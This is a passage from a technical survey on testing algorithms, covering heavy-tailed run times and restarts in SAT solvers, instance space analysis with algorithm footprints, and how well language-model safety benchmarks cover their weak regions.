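| Latin square, 15 rows, 40% filled | 10,000 | 0.153 |
| Latin square, 30 rows, 55% filled | 10,000 | 0.392 |
| School timetabling | 10,000 | 0.219 |
| Logistics planning, Satz solver | 1,442 | 0.360 |
| Logistics planning, Relsat solver | 1,000 | 0.670 |
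| Register allocation in a compiler | 10,000 | 0.102 |

All eight estimates are below 1, and for the samples of 10,000 runs the standard errors are below 0.01. In the two logistics rows, Relsat, which can jump back over several choices at once and learn from dead ends, had a lighter tail than Satz, so the exponent depends on the solver as well as the problem.

Heavy tails were common in these experiments but not universal. Gomes and colleagues saw none when they ran Walksat, a local search method, on the same logistics problem, which agrees with the exponentially distributed running times that Hoos and Stützle found for local search. They also saw none in some easy instances or in any of the unsolvable instances they tried. The unsolvable instances probably lacked heavy tails because a solver can find a solution early by luck, but has to rule out every possibility to prove that none exists.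 Gomes, Fernàndez Camon and colleagues (2005) later stressed the need to characterize more precisely when heavy tails occur.

### Why restarts remove the tail

Suppose a solver restarts with new random choices whenever a run reaches *c* backtracks, and each run succeeds within that limit with probability *q*. The runs are independent, so the total number of backtracks *S* satisfies

P(*S* > *s*) ≤ (1 − *q*)^⌊*s*/*c*⌋

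where ⌊*s*/*c*⌋ is the number of complete runs that fit into *s* backtracks. The right-hand side falls exponentially, so the heavy tail is gone and both the mean and the variance are finite. The mean is at most *c*/*q*. In the Latin square with 11 rows, half of the runs finished within one backtrack. With a cutoff of one, the mean would therefore be at most two backtracks, and the chance of needing more than 20 runs would be about one in a million.

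The best cutoff can be surprisingly low. Gomes and colleagues tried several on a larger logistics problem, which involves moving packages between cities by truck and airplane:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Success rate per run | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With a cutoff of 16, more than 99% of runs fail, but each failure takes so little search that this cutoff requires the least total search in the table. The original deterministic Satz took 108 minutes on this problem, while the randomized version with restarts took 95 seconds on average. On a block-stacking problem with no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

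Luby and colleagues had designed a schedule of runs for cases where the run-time distribution is unknown. The run lengths are powers of two, and the schedule works reasonably well for any distribution. Gomes and colleagues found that it often converged too slowly in practice, and they used trial and error on problems too hard to map fully.

Restarts also help with many distributions that are not power laws, so their success isn't by itself evidence of a power law. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, shows that restarts reduce the mean search time whenever the median is less than half the mean. If a solver restarts at the median, each run has a one-half chance of succeeding, so the average total time is at most twice the median. Lorenz also proved that for every lognormal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed, some cutoff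 lowers the mean, although the gain can be tiny.

Restarts have also worked outside backtrack search. Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega (2008) found heavy-tailed running times in an evolutionary algorithm and used restarts to cut its expected time by up to a factor of ten (*Acceleration of a procedure to generate fractal curves of a given dimension*).

### Twelve variables out of 6,783

Gomes and colleagues suspected that bad early choices caused the very long runs. In many problems, a few critical variables determine most of the others. For example, scheduling the hardest classes can largely determine the rest of a timetable. A solver that sets unimportant variables first can try exponentially many combinations without fixing the mistake that makes them all fail.

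*Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) defined this idea formally. A *backdoor* is a set of variables that, once they have the right values, lets a fast simplification procedure solve the rest of the problem. (This is unrelated to the hidden triggers that AI security researchers call backdoors.) Williams and colleagues recorded which variables a randomized version of Satz had to set before simplification could finish. In the larger logistics problem, 12 of 6,783 variables were enough, and those 12 have only 4,096 combinations of true and false. A circuit design problem needed 53 of 8,704 variables.

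A simple model shows how bad early choices can create a power law. Suppose a solver enters a dead-end part of the search, and each additional level of depth doubles the work. If the dead end continues from one level to the next with probability 0.7, it reaches depth *i* with probability 0.7ⁱ and costs about 2ⁱ steps. Therefore

P(*X* ≥ 2ⁱ) = 0.7ⁱ = (2ⁱ)^(−0.51)

and α is about 0.51. Each level is 0.7 times as likely as the one before but costs twice as much, so it adds 1.4 times as much to the mean, and the total has no limit. If the probability of continuing were 0.4, each level would add only 0.8 times as much as the last and the mean would be finite, with α about 1.3.

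Williams and colleagues proved a related result for a solver that has a constant probability of picking a backdoor variable at each choice. If the backdoor is small enough, a power law bounds the tail of the running time from below. They also showed why restarts help. Suppose the backdoor has *k* true-or-false variables and the solver has at least a 1/*h* chance of picking one of them at each choice. It then has at least a (1/(2*h*))ᵏ chance of picking all *k* in a row and giving them the right values. With *h* = 2 and *k* = log₂ *n*, where *n* is the total number of variables, this bound is 1/*n*², so about *n*² short runs are enough on average.

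The evidence that backdoors cause the observed tails is indirect, because the measurements cover only five practical instances and Williams and colleagues didn't use the backdoor sizes to predict the exponents that Gomes and colleagues had fitted. Later work extended the idea to solvers that learn new clauses as they search. *Learning-Sensitive Backdoors with Restarts* proves that allowing restarts can make the necessary backdoor exponentially smaller, at least for solvers that can't jump back over several choices at once.

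### Telling a power law from its rivals

None of these solvers actually has an infinite mean, because a backtrack search eventually exhausts its finite search tree, which limits how long it can run. Gomes and colleagues credit this point to a personal communication from Hoos in December 1999. They replied that the limit grows exponentially with the size of the problem and that runs generally don't reach it.

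A tester's time limit matters much sooner. If α is 0.466, as in the Latin square with 11 rows, raising the limit tenfold makes the average about 3.4 times as high, so the average depends on the limit as much as on the solver. Leaving out unfinished runs is worse, because the survival plot then bends down near the limit, as it would with a light tail.

Other distributions can also look like power laws over the range a tester can observe. Gomes and colleagues listed the lognormal and the Weibull among distributions with exponentially decaying tails, but a lognormal tail and a Weibull tail with a shape parameter below 1 both fall more slowly than that. Both distributions still have finite means. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and 0.5% of its values above 100,000, the same two figures as for the Latin square, has a mean of about 22,000. Half of that mean comes from values above 475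 million, which occur about four times in a million runs. A sample of 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain none of these values, so its average would be as unreliable as if the mean were infinite.

A straight-line fit, whether by eye or by least squares, is therefore weak evidence. Clauset and colleagues trace the practice to Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century. They generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 1.5, in the notation used here, and fitted lines to logarithmic plots. Fits to histograms gave α estimates of 0.39 and 0.19, which wrongly imply an infinite mean. Fits to survival plots came much closer, at about 1.48 and 1.49, but their stated errors were far too small. The Hill estimator gave 1.50.

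Clauset and colleagues recommend a longer procedure:

1. Estimate the threshold and the exponent from the data.
2. Calculate how often data from a true power law would fit at least as badly, and reject the power law if the answer is 10% or less.
3. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with its likelihood under rivals such as the lognormal and the exponential.

When they applied this to 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws, some passed and others failed. Gomes and colleagues had plotted the tails and estimated the exponents, but didn't report the other two checks. Their plots are straight over several orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that the tails are far heavier than exponential, but weaker evidence that they follow a power law.

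Later work on local search shows that this distinction matters in practice. Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, took SAT instances and added randomly chosen clauses that followed from the original ones. The difficulty of the modified instances for local search solvers had a long-tailed distribution, but a nearly lognormal curve fit it very well. They also warn about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Clauset and colleagues use in their second step. This statistic measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted curves. If a fit predicts that 0.1% of runs exceed some time and the true share is 0.2%, the prediction is off by a factor of two but the gap is only 0.001. Fitting only the values above a threshold reduces this problem but doesn't remove it at the far end of the tail.

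The choice of curve matters most for predictions beyond the longest run in the sample. For the Latin square, take two curves that both put 0.5% of runs above 100,000 backtracks. A power law with α = 0.466 predicts that about 68 runs in a million would exceed a billion backtracks, while the lognormal curve predicts about two.

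## Instance spaces and footprints, 2009 to 2023

A run-time distribution describes an algorithm's behavior on one instance. It doesn't show which properties make that instance hard or which kinds of instances remain untested. After 2009, Kate Smith-Miles, a mathematician in Melbourne, worked on both problems with several coauthors. They measured the properties of test instances and used these measurements to place each instance on a two-dimensional map called the *instance space*.

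### Rice's selection problem

The idea of using measured properties, or *features*, goes back to Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a report that became a journal article in 1976. The framework has four parts: the problems *x* to be solved, their features *f(x)*, the available algorithms *A*, and the performance *p(A, x)* of each algorithm on each problem. The aim is to find a rule *S* that uses only the features to pick an algorithm, *S(f(x))*, that performs as well as possible on *x*. For a random SAT formula, one feature is the ratio of clauses to variables, since the hardest formulas have a ratio near 4.3.

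Rice considered the choice of features one of the most important and most nebulous parts of the problem. According to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Search*, Guo showed in 2003 that the selection problem is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every case. In practice, people run several algorithms on a sample of instances and use machine learning to find a rule that fits the results. Smith-Miles's survey, *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009), traces this approach to machine-learning researchers in the early 1990s. People in other fields had worked on the same problem under different names.

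A selection rule can be accurate on the sample and still fail on instances unlike any in it. Smith-Miles and her coauthors therefore added a map that shows a tester how varied the sample is. They also marked the regions where each algorithm does well, called its *footprints*. One of their aims was to find where a small change in a problem's structure makes an algorithm fail. *Performance Analysis of Continuous Black-Box Optimization Algorithms via Footprints in Instance Space* (Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2017) credits the term "footprint" to Corne and Reynolds.

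### From features to a map

Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2022), in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, divide the method into six steps:

1. Collect the features of each instance and the performance of each algorithm on it.
2. Select the most useful features and project the instances onto two dimensions.
3. Train models to predict where each algorithm will do well.
4. Draw and measure the footprints.
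5. Inspect the map for gaps and for results that the features don't explain.
6. Add instances, features or algorithms where necessary, and repeat from step 2.

Before the second step, the tester must define good performance. The standard can be absolute, such as accuracy above 80%, or relative, such as accuracy within 5% of the best algorithm's. The software then finds features that correlate with performance and sorts them by similarity into groups, ten by default. It tries combinations with one feature from each group and keeps the combination that best predicts good performance.

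Let the matrix *F* hold the selected features, with one column per instance, and let *Y* hold the performance of the algorithms. The map coordinates are *Z* = *AF*, where *A* is a matrix with two rows, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the features. The software chooses *A* and two further matrices, *B* and *C*, to minimize

‖*F* − *BZ*‖² + ‖*Y* − *CZ*‖²

The first term is the error in estimating the features from an instance's position on the map, and the second is the error in estimating performance. When the total is small, most features and most performance scores rise steadily across the map, which makes it easy to see which features are associated with failure. Principal component analysis, the usual way to reduce data to two dimensions, uses only the variation in the features, not performance.

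For step 3, the software trains a separate classifier for each algorithm, using only the two map coordinates. If no classifier predicts good performance for an instance, the software defaults to the algorithm with the best average and marks the instance as having no strong candidate.

### Where instances could exist

The tested instances usually fill only part of the space that instances could occupy. Smith-Miles and Muñoz estimate the full space using the lowest and highest value of each selected feature. With *n* features, these extremes have 2ⁿ combinations, which form the corners of a box around all the tested instances.

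If two features nearly always rise and fall together, an instance is unlikely to have a high value of one and a low value of the other, so the method drops the corners of the box with that combination. With seven features the box has 128 corners, and one strongly correlated pair removes half of them. The method projects the remaining corners onto the map and draws the smallest convex outline that contains them.

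Empty areas inside the outline correspond to combinations of features that seem possible but nobody has tested. Someone who looks at one feature at a time could miss them. For example, a set of timetabling problems might include some with many courses and some with very few spare seats, but none with both.

The outline's accuracy depends on the limits set for each feature. Theory supplies some of these limits; for example, the density of a graph must lie between 0 and 1. The other limits come from the tested instances, so the outline can't show that more extreme instances are possible. Dropping corners carries a similar risk. If two features are correlated only because the testers collected a one-sided sample, the method removes the combinations that the sample lacks.

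### Measuring a footprint

To draw a footprint, the software takes the instances on which an algorithm did well, finds dense clusters among them and ignores isolated points. It then draws a tight outline around each cluster. Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe the result by four properties:

- *Location* is the part of the map that the footprint covers, and so the kinds of instances on which to expect good performance.
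- *Area* is its size, as a share of the area that contains all the tested instances.
- *Density* is the number of instances per unit of area, relative to the average for the map.
- *Purity* is the share of instances inside the footprint on which the algorithm did well. (Smith-Miles and Muñoz word this differently in their text; this is the formula in their algorithm.)

Suppose a map has an area of 20 and contains 400 instances, and a footprint with an area of 5 contains 150 of them. The algorithm did well on 120 of those 150. The footprint's area is 5/20, or 25%, of the map's. It has 30 instances per unit of area and the map averages 20, so its density is 150% of the map's. Its purity is 120/150, or 80%.

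The footprints of two algorithms can overlap when they represent good performance, because both algorithms can do well on the same instances. When footprints represent the best performance, an overlap means the evidence conflicts, so the software compares the two algorithms' purity within the overlap and removes that area from the footprint of the one with lower purity there. If one algorithm is best on 35 of the 50 instances in the overlap and the other on 15, the area stays in the first algorithm's footprint. The 15 instances where the first algorithm lost also stay in its footprint and lower the footprint's purity.

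Purity is itself an average, so it doesn't show whether the 30 instances in this example where the algorithm did badly are scattered across the footprint or clustered in one part of it.

### Two timetabling programs

Smith-Miles and Muñoz illustrate the method with university timetabling, in which a program assigns lectures to rooms and times with as few conflicts as possible. They compared two of the top programs from a 2007 international competition, one based on simulated annealing and the other on tabu search. Only 21 of their 8,199 instances were real, all from the University of Udine. The rest came from a random generator or a version that they had adjusted to produce more realistic timetables and to bring out differences between the programs.

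| Source of instances | Annealing better | Tabu search better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generator | 475 | 957 | 3,060 |
| Adjusted generator | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 |
| University of Udine | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 2,096 (26%) | 2,409 (29%) | 3,694 (45%) |

Tabu search has a slight lead in the totals, but that lead depends on the mix of instances. Annealing won more often on the more realistic timetables from the adjusted generator.

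The software selected seven of 32 features for the map. The main differences between the programs involved teacher conflicts and slack, the number of seats beyond those the courses need. Annealing did best when there were few teacher conflicts and more than 400 spare seats, while tabu search did best with 200 to 400. With many teacher conflicts, the two usually performed alike.

Always choosing tabu search would have produced the best available result for 74.4% of timetables. Choosing the algorithm by the timetable's position on the map raised this to 87.7%. But this reduced the average number of conflicts only from 949.9 to 948.9, and a perfect choice every time would have reduced it only to 948.1.

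The footprints give a different view of the same results. For the "best" footprints, Smith-Miles and Muñoz broke ties at random.

| | Annealing | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|
| Good: area | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Good: density | 100.5% | 103.7% |
| Good: purity | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Best: area | 36.5% | 29.6% |
| Best: density | 89.1% | 116.1% |
| Best: purity | 74.7% | 73.0% |

Annealing won on fewer instances but has the larger "best" footprint, because its wins are spread over a wider and sparser part of the map. A success rate weights every test instance equally, whereas a footprint's area weights every part of the map equally, however many instances it contains. The success rate a university should expect depends on the timetables it has to solve, so neither figure provides it.

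About a third of the map belongs to neither "best" footprint, because it has too few instances or the results there are too mixed. Many of the real Udine timetables lie in an area where the evidence favors neither program. These real timetables have fewer teacher conflicts than the generated ones, so thousands of generated timetables provided little information about them.

### Filling the gaps

In 2018 the same group used an instance space to examine the datasets that machine-learning researchers use to test classifiers. The group collected 235 datasets, 210 of them from the UCI repository, and ran ten classification algorithms on each. It counted a result as good if the algorithm misclassified at most 20% of cases. J48, a decision-tree method, had the largest footprint, covering 63.7% of the instance space, and the smallest footprint covered 8.5%.

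Most of the algorithms failed in similar parts of the map, so the datasets did little to distinguish them. The map also had large empty areas. On one isolated dataset near an empty area, only J48 had an acceptable error rate. This could reflect a particular strength of J48, but one dataset is too little evidence for a footprint. Four of the ten algorithms had a "best" footprint of zero even though each was the best choice for some datasets, because those datasets were scattered.

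Adding more datasets from existing collections helped only a little. The group added 247 datasets from another repository, OpenML, but 49 were duplicates. Many fell in areas the first collection had already covered, though some filled an empty corner.

The group therefore tried to generate datasets for chosen points on the map. It started with random data of the same size as the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and changed the data step by step until the features approached a target. When the target was Iris, the algorithms' performance on the generated datasets differed from their performance on the original by 3.0% on average. This suggests that the features captured most of what affected the algorithms' performance, at least for small datasets like this.

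Other targets lay far from Iris. The generated datasets moved toward them but didn't reach all of them within the available computing time. The group couldn't tell whether datasets of that size can exist at the remaining points or whether the search had stopped too early. So an empty area on a map may be a gap in the tests or an area where no instances exist.

Filling gaps in an instance space can change a conclusion. According to the *Optimization Problems* page on the MATILDA website, a 2015 study generated new 100-node graphs for graph coloring, and the results challenged conclusions based only on graphs from existing generators. Muñoz and Smith-Miles's *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization* similarly generates test functions by evolving them toward chosen points in the space.

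### Two-thirds of the driving scenarios missing

*Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2022) also applied the method to safety testing, using 28,946 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software. The car crashed or came too close to something in 12,930 of them. The method selected ten features from 61 candidates, which included the car's initial speed, the weather and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

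Neelofar and Aleti calculated how much of the possible space the tests covered:

coverage = (area of the densely tested regions)/(area inside the outline) = 29.84/91.28 ≈ 32.7%

About two-thirds of the space was therefore untested, even though the collection held nearly 29,000 scenarios. Coverage was 50.0% for a second set of tests, which checked whether a car stayed in its lane on difficult roads. *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) uses the same measure to judge whether a set of driving tests is sufficient.

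The map also showed that features can matter in combination. Hard braking tended to go with collisions when the traffic light was green or there was no light, but not when it was red. Neelofar and Aleti's explanation is that the cars behind have stopped or slowed down at a red light but are otherwise moving at full speed.

They don't recommend aiming for 100% coverage, because simulations are expensive. They suggest adding tests in the parts of the map where failures are already common. This finds more failures efficiently, but because it relies on existing results, it would miss a cluster of failures in an empty region far from the known ones.

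Coverage also has no fixed relation to risk on the road, because the calculation uses only the range of each feature and the correlations between features, not how often each combination occurs in traffic. The untested two-thirds could contain situations that drivers encounter every day or almost never.

### What the map leaves out

Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023), in *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, acknowledge that the insights from the map are "highly dependent on the test instances and features used". If no feature measures the property that causes a failure, instances with and without that property can appear at the same point. The same limit applies to later maps of language models' weaknesses. Low purity can warn that a feature is missing, but only if the tests include instances both with and without the property.

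Several sets of features can also work almost equally well. Neelofar and Aleti trained a classifier to predict which Apollo scenarios would be unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe cases found, was 0.870 with the ten selected features and 0.781 with randomly chosen ones. The selected features were clearly better, but a map based on other reasonable features would have a different outline and probably a different coverage figure.

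*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) compared features of the road with features of the car's behavior in 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests. The two kinds together predicted lane departures better than either did alone. But a tester who wants to avoid running a simulation can't use the behavior features, because they become known only during or after the run.

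The threshold for good performance can matter just as much. In the timetabling study, a program's result counted as good only if it had no more conflicts than the other program's. Both programs solved the Udine timetables well, and when one lost, the difference was very small. But the classifiers predicted bad performance around many of these timetables because neither program won consistently there. Elsewhere on the map, both programs produced timetables with many conflicts but tied, so both results counted as good. An absolute limit on conflicts could have changed whether each area was marked good or bad.

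The projection loses some information. The timetabling map gives almost opposite weights to two features, the average number of teacher conflicts and a measure of how hard the courses are to schedule without clashes. Raising either one by a standard deviation, on the scale the software uses, moves an instance by about one unit. Raising both moves it by only 0.09 units, so two quite different instances can appear side by side.

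The classification study measured this loss. For half of the features and algorithms, position on the map accounted for less than 65% of the variation. The figure was 91% for the best-represented feature and 12% for the worst. Failures that cluster tightly in ten dimensions can therefore be scattered among successes on the map.

The method also uses a single performance value for each algorithm on each instance. For a randomized algorithm, that value replaces the whole run-time distribution.

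### Clusters in place of areas

In *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, Nikolikj, Doerr, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) define a footprint as sets of instances that are easy or hard for one algorithm, together with the features that explain the difference. They do not use a projection shared by all algorithms.

The method first trains a model to predict the algorithm's performance from an instance's features. It then uses a technique called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, and describes the instance by those contributions. Finally, it sorts the instances into four groups, according to whether the algorithm did well and whether the model's prediction was close. It leaves a result unexplained if the prediction was poor. A tester can therefore separate failures that the features explain from those that they don't.

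Nikolikj and colleagues tried this on an optimization algorithm, using 24 standard test functions with five variants each. They took the median of 30 runs on each variant and repeated the analysis five times, each time holding out a different variant of every function. The algorithm always did well on three functions and always did badly on six, and the model predicted these results closely in every repeat. On five other functions, the algorithm always did well but the model predicted its results poorly, so the features couldn't explain the success.

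This approach still requires thresholds. Nikolikj and colleagues counted a prediction as close if its error was at most 15%, a value they chose for illustration, and some variants changed groups because their error was 17%. The groups also depend on the prediction model. In one of the five rounds, a random forest put four functions in the group with good performance and close predictions, while a nearest-neighbor model put eight there.

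Each algorithm also has its own space, because the contributions come from a model of that algorithm alone. Nikolikj and colleagues therefore warn against using these footprints to compare algorithms. The groups contain only tested instances and have no outer boundary, so they can't reveal gaps the way an instance space can.

### Trying other features

Smith-Miles and Muñoz treat the first map as a starting point. If a classifier predicts an algorithm's performance poorly, they consider how the algorithm works and what could make it fail, then look for features that might explain the errors. In the timetabling study, the classifiers were right 81.0% of the time for annealing and 77.3% for tabu search, which suggested that the features missed some source of difficulty. A later study added 54 real timetables, more features and newer programs.

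New features or instances can change the axes of the map, so a rise in coverage from one version to the next doesn't necessarily mean the tests have improved. Smith-Miles and Muñoz would stop adding instances and features when the instances fill the outline, the features explain performance well, and the software no longer selects any new features they propose. They expect the work to resume whenever someone tests a new algorithm or finds instances with unfamiliar properties. The stopping rule covers only features that someone has thought to measure, so a map can meet it and still lack an important one.

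## Safety benchmarks and the weak regions they miss, 2022 to 2026

Designers of safety benchmarks for language models usually write prompts for a list of risks and publish the share on which a model failed. Unlike the testers who mapped timetables and driving scenarios, they seldom map their prompts or look for gaps between them. Researchers have recently examined what these lists cover, and some have developed ways to find *weak regions*, groups of similar inputs on which a model fails far more often than it does on average.

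### Known risks, scored pass or fail

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They recorded which risks each benchmark was designed to detect, how it measured them and how the measurements related to real-world harm. They sorted the risks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid based on whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

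| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with test prompts chosen in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New examples of known risks, found by searching | 33 (16%) |
| Problems known from other research but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 (2%) |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 (1%) |

A bias test that changes only the demographic group mentioned in a sentence belongs in the first row. The third row includes tests of how a model behaves when its inputs differ from its training data, which machine-learning researchers have studied for years.

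Testing known risks with fixed prompts helps developers check whether an old problem has returned and compare models on the same inputs. But a good score applies only to the kinds of failure that the benchmark's designers thought of. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit account of their blind spots.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without a confidence interval. Yu and colleagues object to calling such a rate a "probability" of unsafe behavior. They prefer terms such as "observed frequency", because the rate describes a model's responses to particular prompts and could change if other prompts were selected.

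### How the mix of prompts sets the score

Suppose two hypothetical models, C and D, receive both common and rare kinds of prompts. Model C fails on 0.5% of the common prompts and 10% of the rare ones, while Model D fails on 2% of both. If 95% of the test prompts are common, Model C's failure rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%

which is less than half of Model D's 2%. If the test contains equal numbers of common and rare prompts, Model C's rate is

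0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.25%

and Model D wins easily. The models haven't changed, only the test. The ranking reverses when rare prompts make up about 15.8% of the total.

The first mix may be a better guide to the total number of failures in ordinary use, while the second makes the weakness on rare prompts easier to see. In a test of 1,000 prompts with the 95/5 mix, only 50 are rare, and we would expect Model C to fail on five of them. Publishing the two rates separately lets users apply their own mix, but testers can do this only if they know which prompts belong together.

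Real failure rates also differ between groups. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, on four categories of AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. For each category, they multiplied the share of prompts the model didn't refuse by how often the category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

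| Category | Not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

(The last column follows from their formula. The values they print for violence and sexual content, equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200, don't.)

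The failure rate varies by a factor of nine between categories, but the estimated number of failures varies by a factor of about 800. If every category counts equally, the average failure rate is 10.4%. If each counts in proportion to its share of real queries, the average is 15.4%, and sexual content accounts for about 85% of the failures.

These estimates assume that real queries in a category resemble the benchmark's prompts. That is doubtful, because many people who mention violence aren't asking for anything a model should refuse. The calculation is therefore better for showing how the mix of categories affects the overall rate than for predicting how many harmful responses users receive.

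### Uneven failures within and between categories

One remedy is narrower categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) combined the categories of ten earlier safety datasets and split up the vague ones, such as "illegal activities", producing 44 categories. Narrower categories help if failures cluster within them, but people defined these categories before seeing where any model fails.

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how nine leading models act as agents and found very large differences between types of behavior. They cut off records of real work sessions just before an agent made a mistake and asked the models for the next step. A panel of three models, two of them among the nine tested, graded each response from 0 to 5, and a response passed if its average grade was at least 4.

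The nine models passed 26.7% of the tests on average. They passed 67.9% of the tests that required a correctly written tool command, but only 8.1% of those that required checking something before proceeding, such as reading the error log after a background job fails before trying again. Overall pass rates for individual models ranged only from 22.9% to 33.5%, so results varied much more by type of behavior than by model.

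Min and colleagues chose only situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these numbers aren't failure rates for ordinary work. Comparing the behaviors is more informative, although some of the gap could come from how hard the selected situations were.

A benchmark of single prompts also can't cover long conversations. The tests in *TraceDance* start partway through a session, and a tester can restrict them to sessions with more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of context. The tester can then measure a separate failure rate for long sessions.

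Languages other than English also receive little testing. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) cataloged 195 safety benchmarks and found that 165 of them, or 85%, were only in English. This count does not establish how much more often models fail in other languages, but *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence on the quality of their answers. It mapped the scores of two older models, Llama-2 7B and the ten-times-larger Llama-2 70B. The larger model scored higher across much of the map, but its scores were still low in a region consisting mainly of multilingual prompts. A model's average can therefore improve while a weak region stays largely unchanged.

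Some weak regions are very small. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules significantly more often on a widely published test prompt than on other versions of it, even versions with the same meaning and about the same length. They suggest that the published prompt had entered the training data. A benchmark that includes only this prompt would make the models look less safe than they are on other versions of the same request.

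### Weak concepts and missing concepts

A tester can look for groups in the model's internal activity instead of using categories that people have chosen. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as cooking times or polite refusals.

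For each concept *c*, they calculated a weighted average of the model's results on a benchmark:

score(*c*) = Σ *mᵢsᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

where *mᵢ* is the model's result on question *i*, from 0 to 1, and *sᵢ* is how strongly the question activates the concept. Suppose a model fails a question with an activation of 4 and passes two others with activations of 1 and 0. Its plain average is 67%, but its score for the concept is 1/5, or 20%.

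The same activations show which concepts a benchmark leaves out. Bohacek and colleagues found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing entirely from a set of ten benchmarks. These included explaining the assistant's limitations and asking for more information. Keeping professional boundaries in role-play was among the least tested concepts. The model Llama 3.1 8B had some of its lowest scores on concepts related to politely rejecting inappropriate requests.

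The ten benchmarks test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests. A low score for "polite rejection" therefore means that the model did badly on questions of these kinds that happened to activate the concept. Bohacek and colleagues also warn that a concept can score badly just because it appears in the hardest questions. The evidence that the benchmarks cover refusals poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model handles them badly.

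Like an instance space, this method can't find a gap for which it has no feature. If the model has no internal representation of a concept, the method will miss both the model's weakness on that concept and the gap in the benchmark.

### A tree of capabilities

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, group test questions at several levels of detail at once. Their method builds a tree in four stages:

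1. A language model describes the ability that each question requires.
2. Another program turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups, then splits each group again, until every question stands alone.
4. A language model writes a description of each group, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

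The program then goes down the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group as a weakness only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. Otherwise it continues down the tree. If a model is good at arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, for example, the program should report abstract algebra instead of algebra in general.

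On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze geometric figures. To check that the tree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in artificial results, and their method generally recovered them more accurately than two earlier methods. They also trained a model on new examples aimed at the weaknesses their method had identified, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose 2.5 times as much as with the same amount of general mathematics training.

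*EvalTree* also found a problem with a grader. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below some much weaker models on one group of prompts. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The apparent weakness came from the voters' preferences, so training either model to rank higher on these prompts could have made it less safe.

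Zeng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and chat, where failures are common. Safety failures are often much rarer, which makes the statistical test less useful. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1% and a group has 50 prompts, each with one response. A group with a true failure rate of 1% has an 8.9% chance of producing two or more failures, so at least three are needed for significance at the 5% level. A group with a true failure rate of 4% produces three or more only about 32% of the time, so the test would usually miss it.

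False alarms are also likely when a tree has many groups. If 100 groups were all exactly at the threshold, a test at the 5% level would flag up to five of them on average. *EvalTree* doesn't correct for this, so a tester has to choose a stricter threshold or check the groups on new prompts.

### Boxes instead of points

An embedding usually represents a prompt as a point, and two prompts on the same topic lie close together even if one is much harder. A few hard prompts can therefore make a whole cluster look weak. For example, "write a romantic story" and "write a romantic adventure story about a robot" would probably be close together, but a model may do well on the first and badly on the second.

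Bhuiya and colleagues represent each prompt as a box in a space with many dimensions. General prompts have large boxes, and more specific prompts have smaller boxes that lie mostly inside them. To measure how far prompt *a* is a special case of prompt *b*, they calculate

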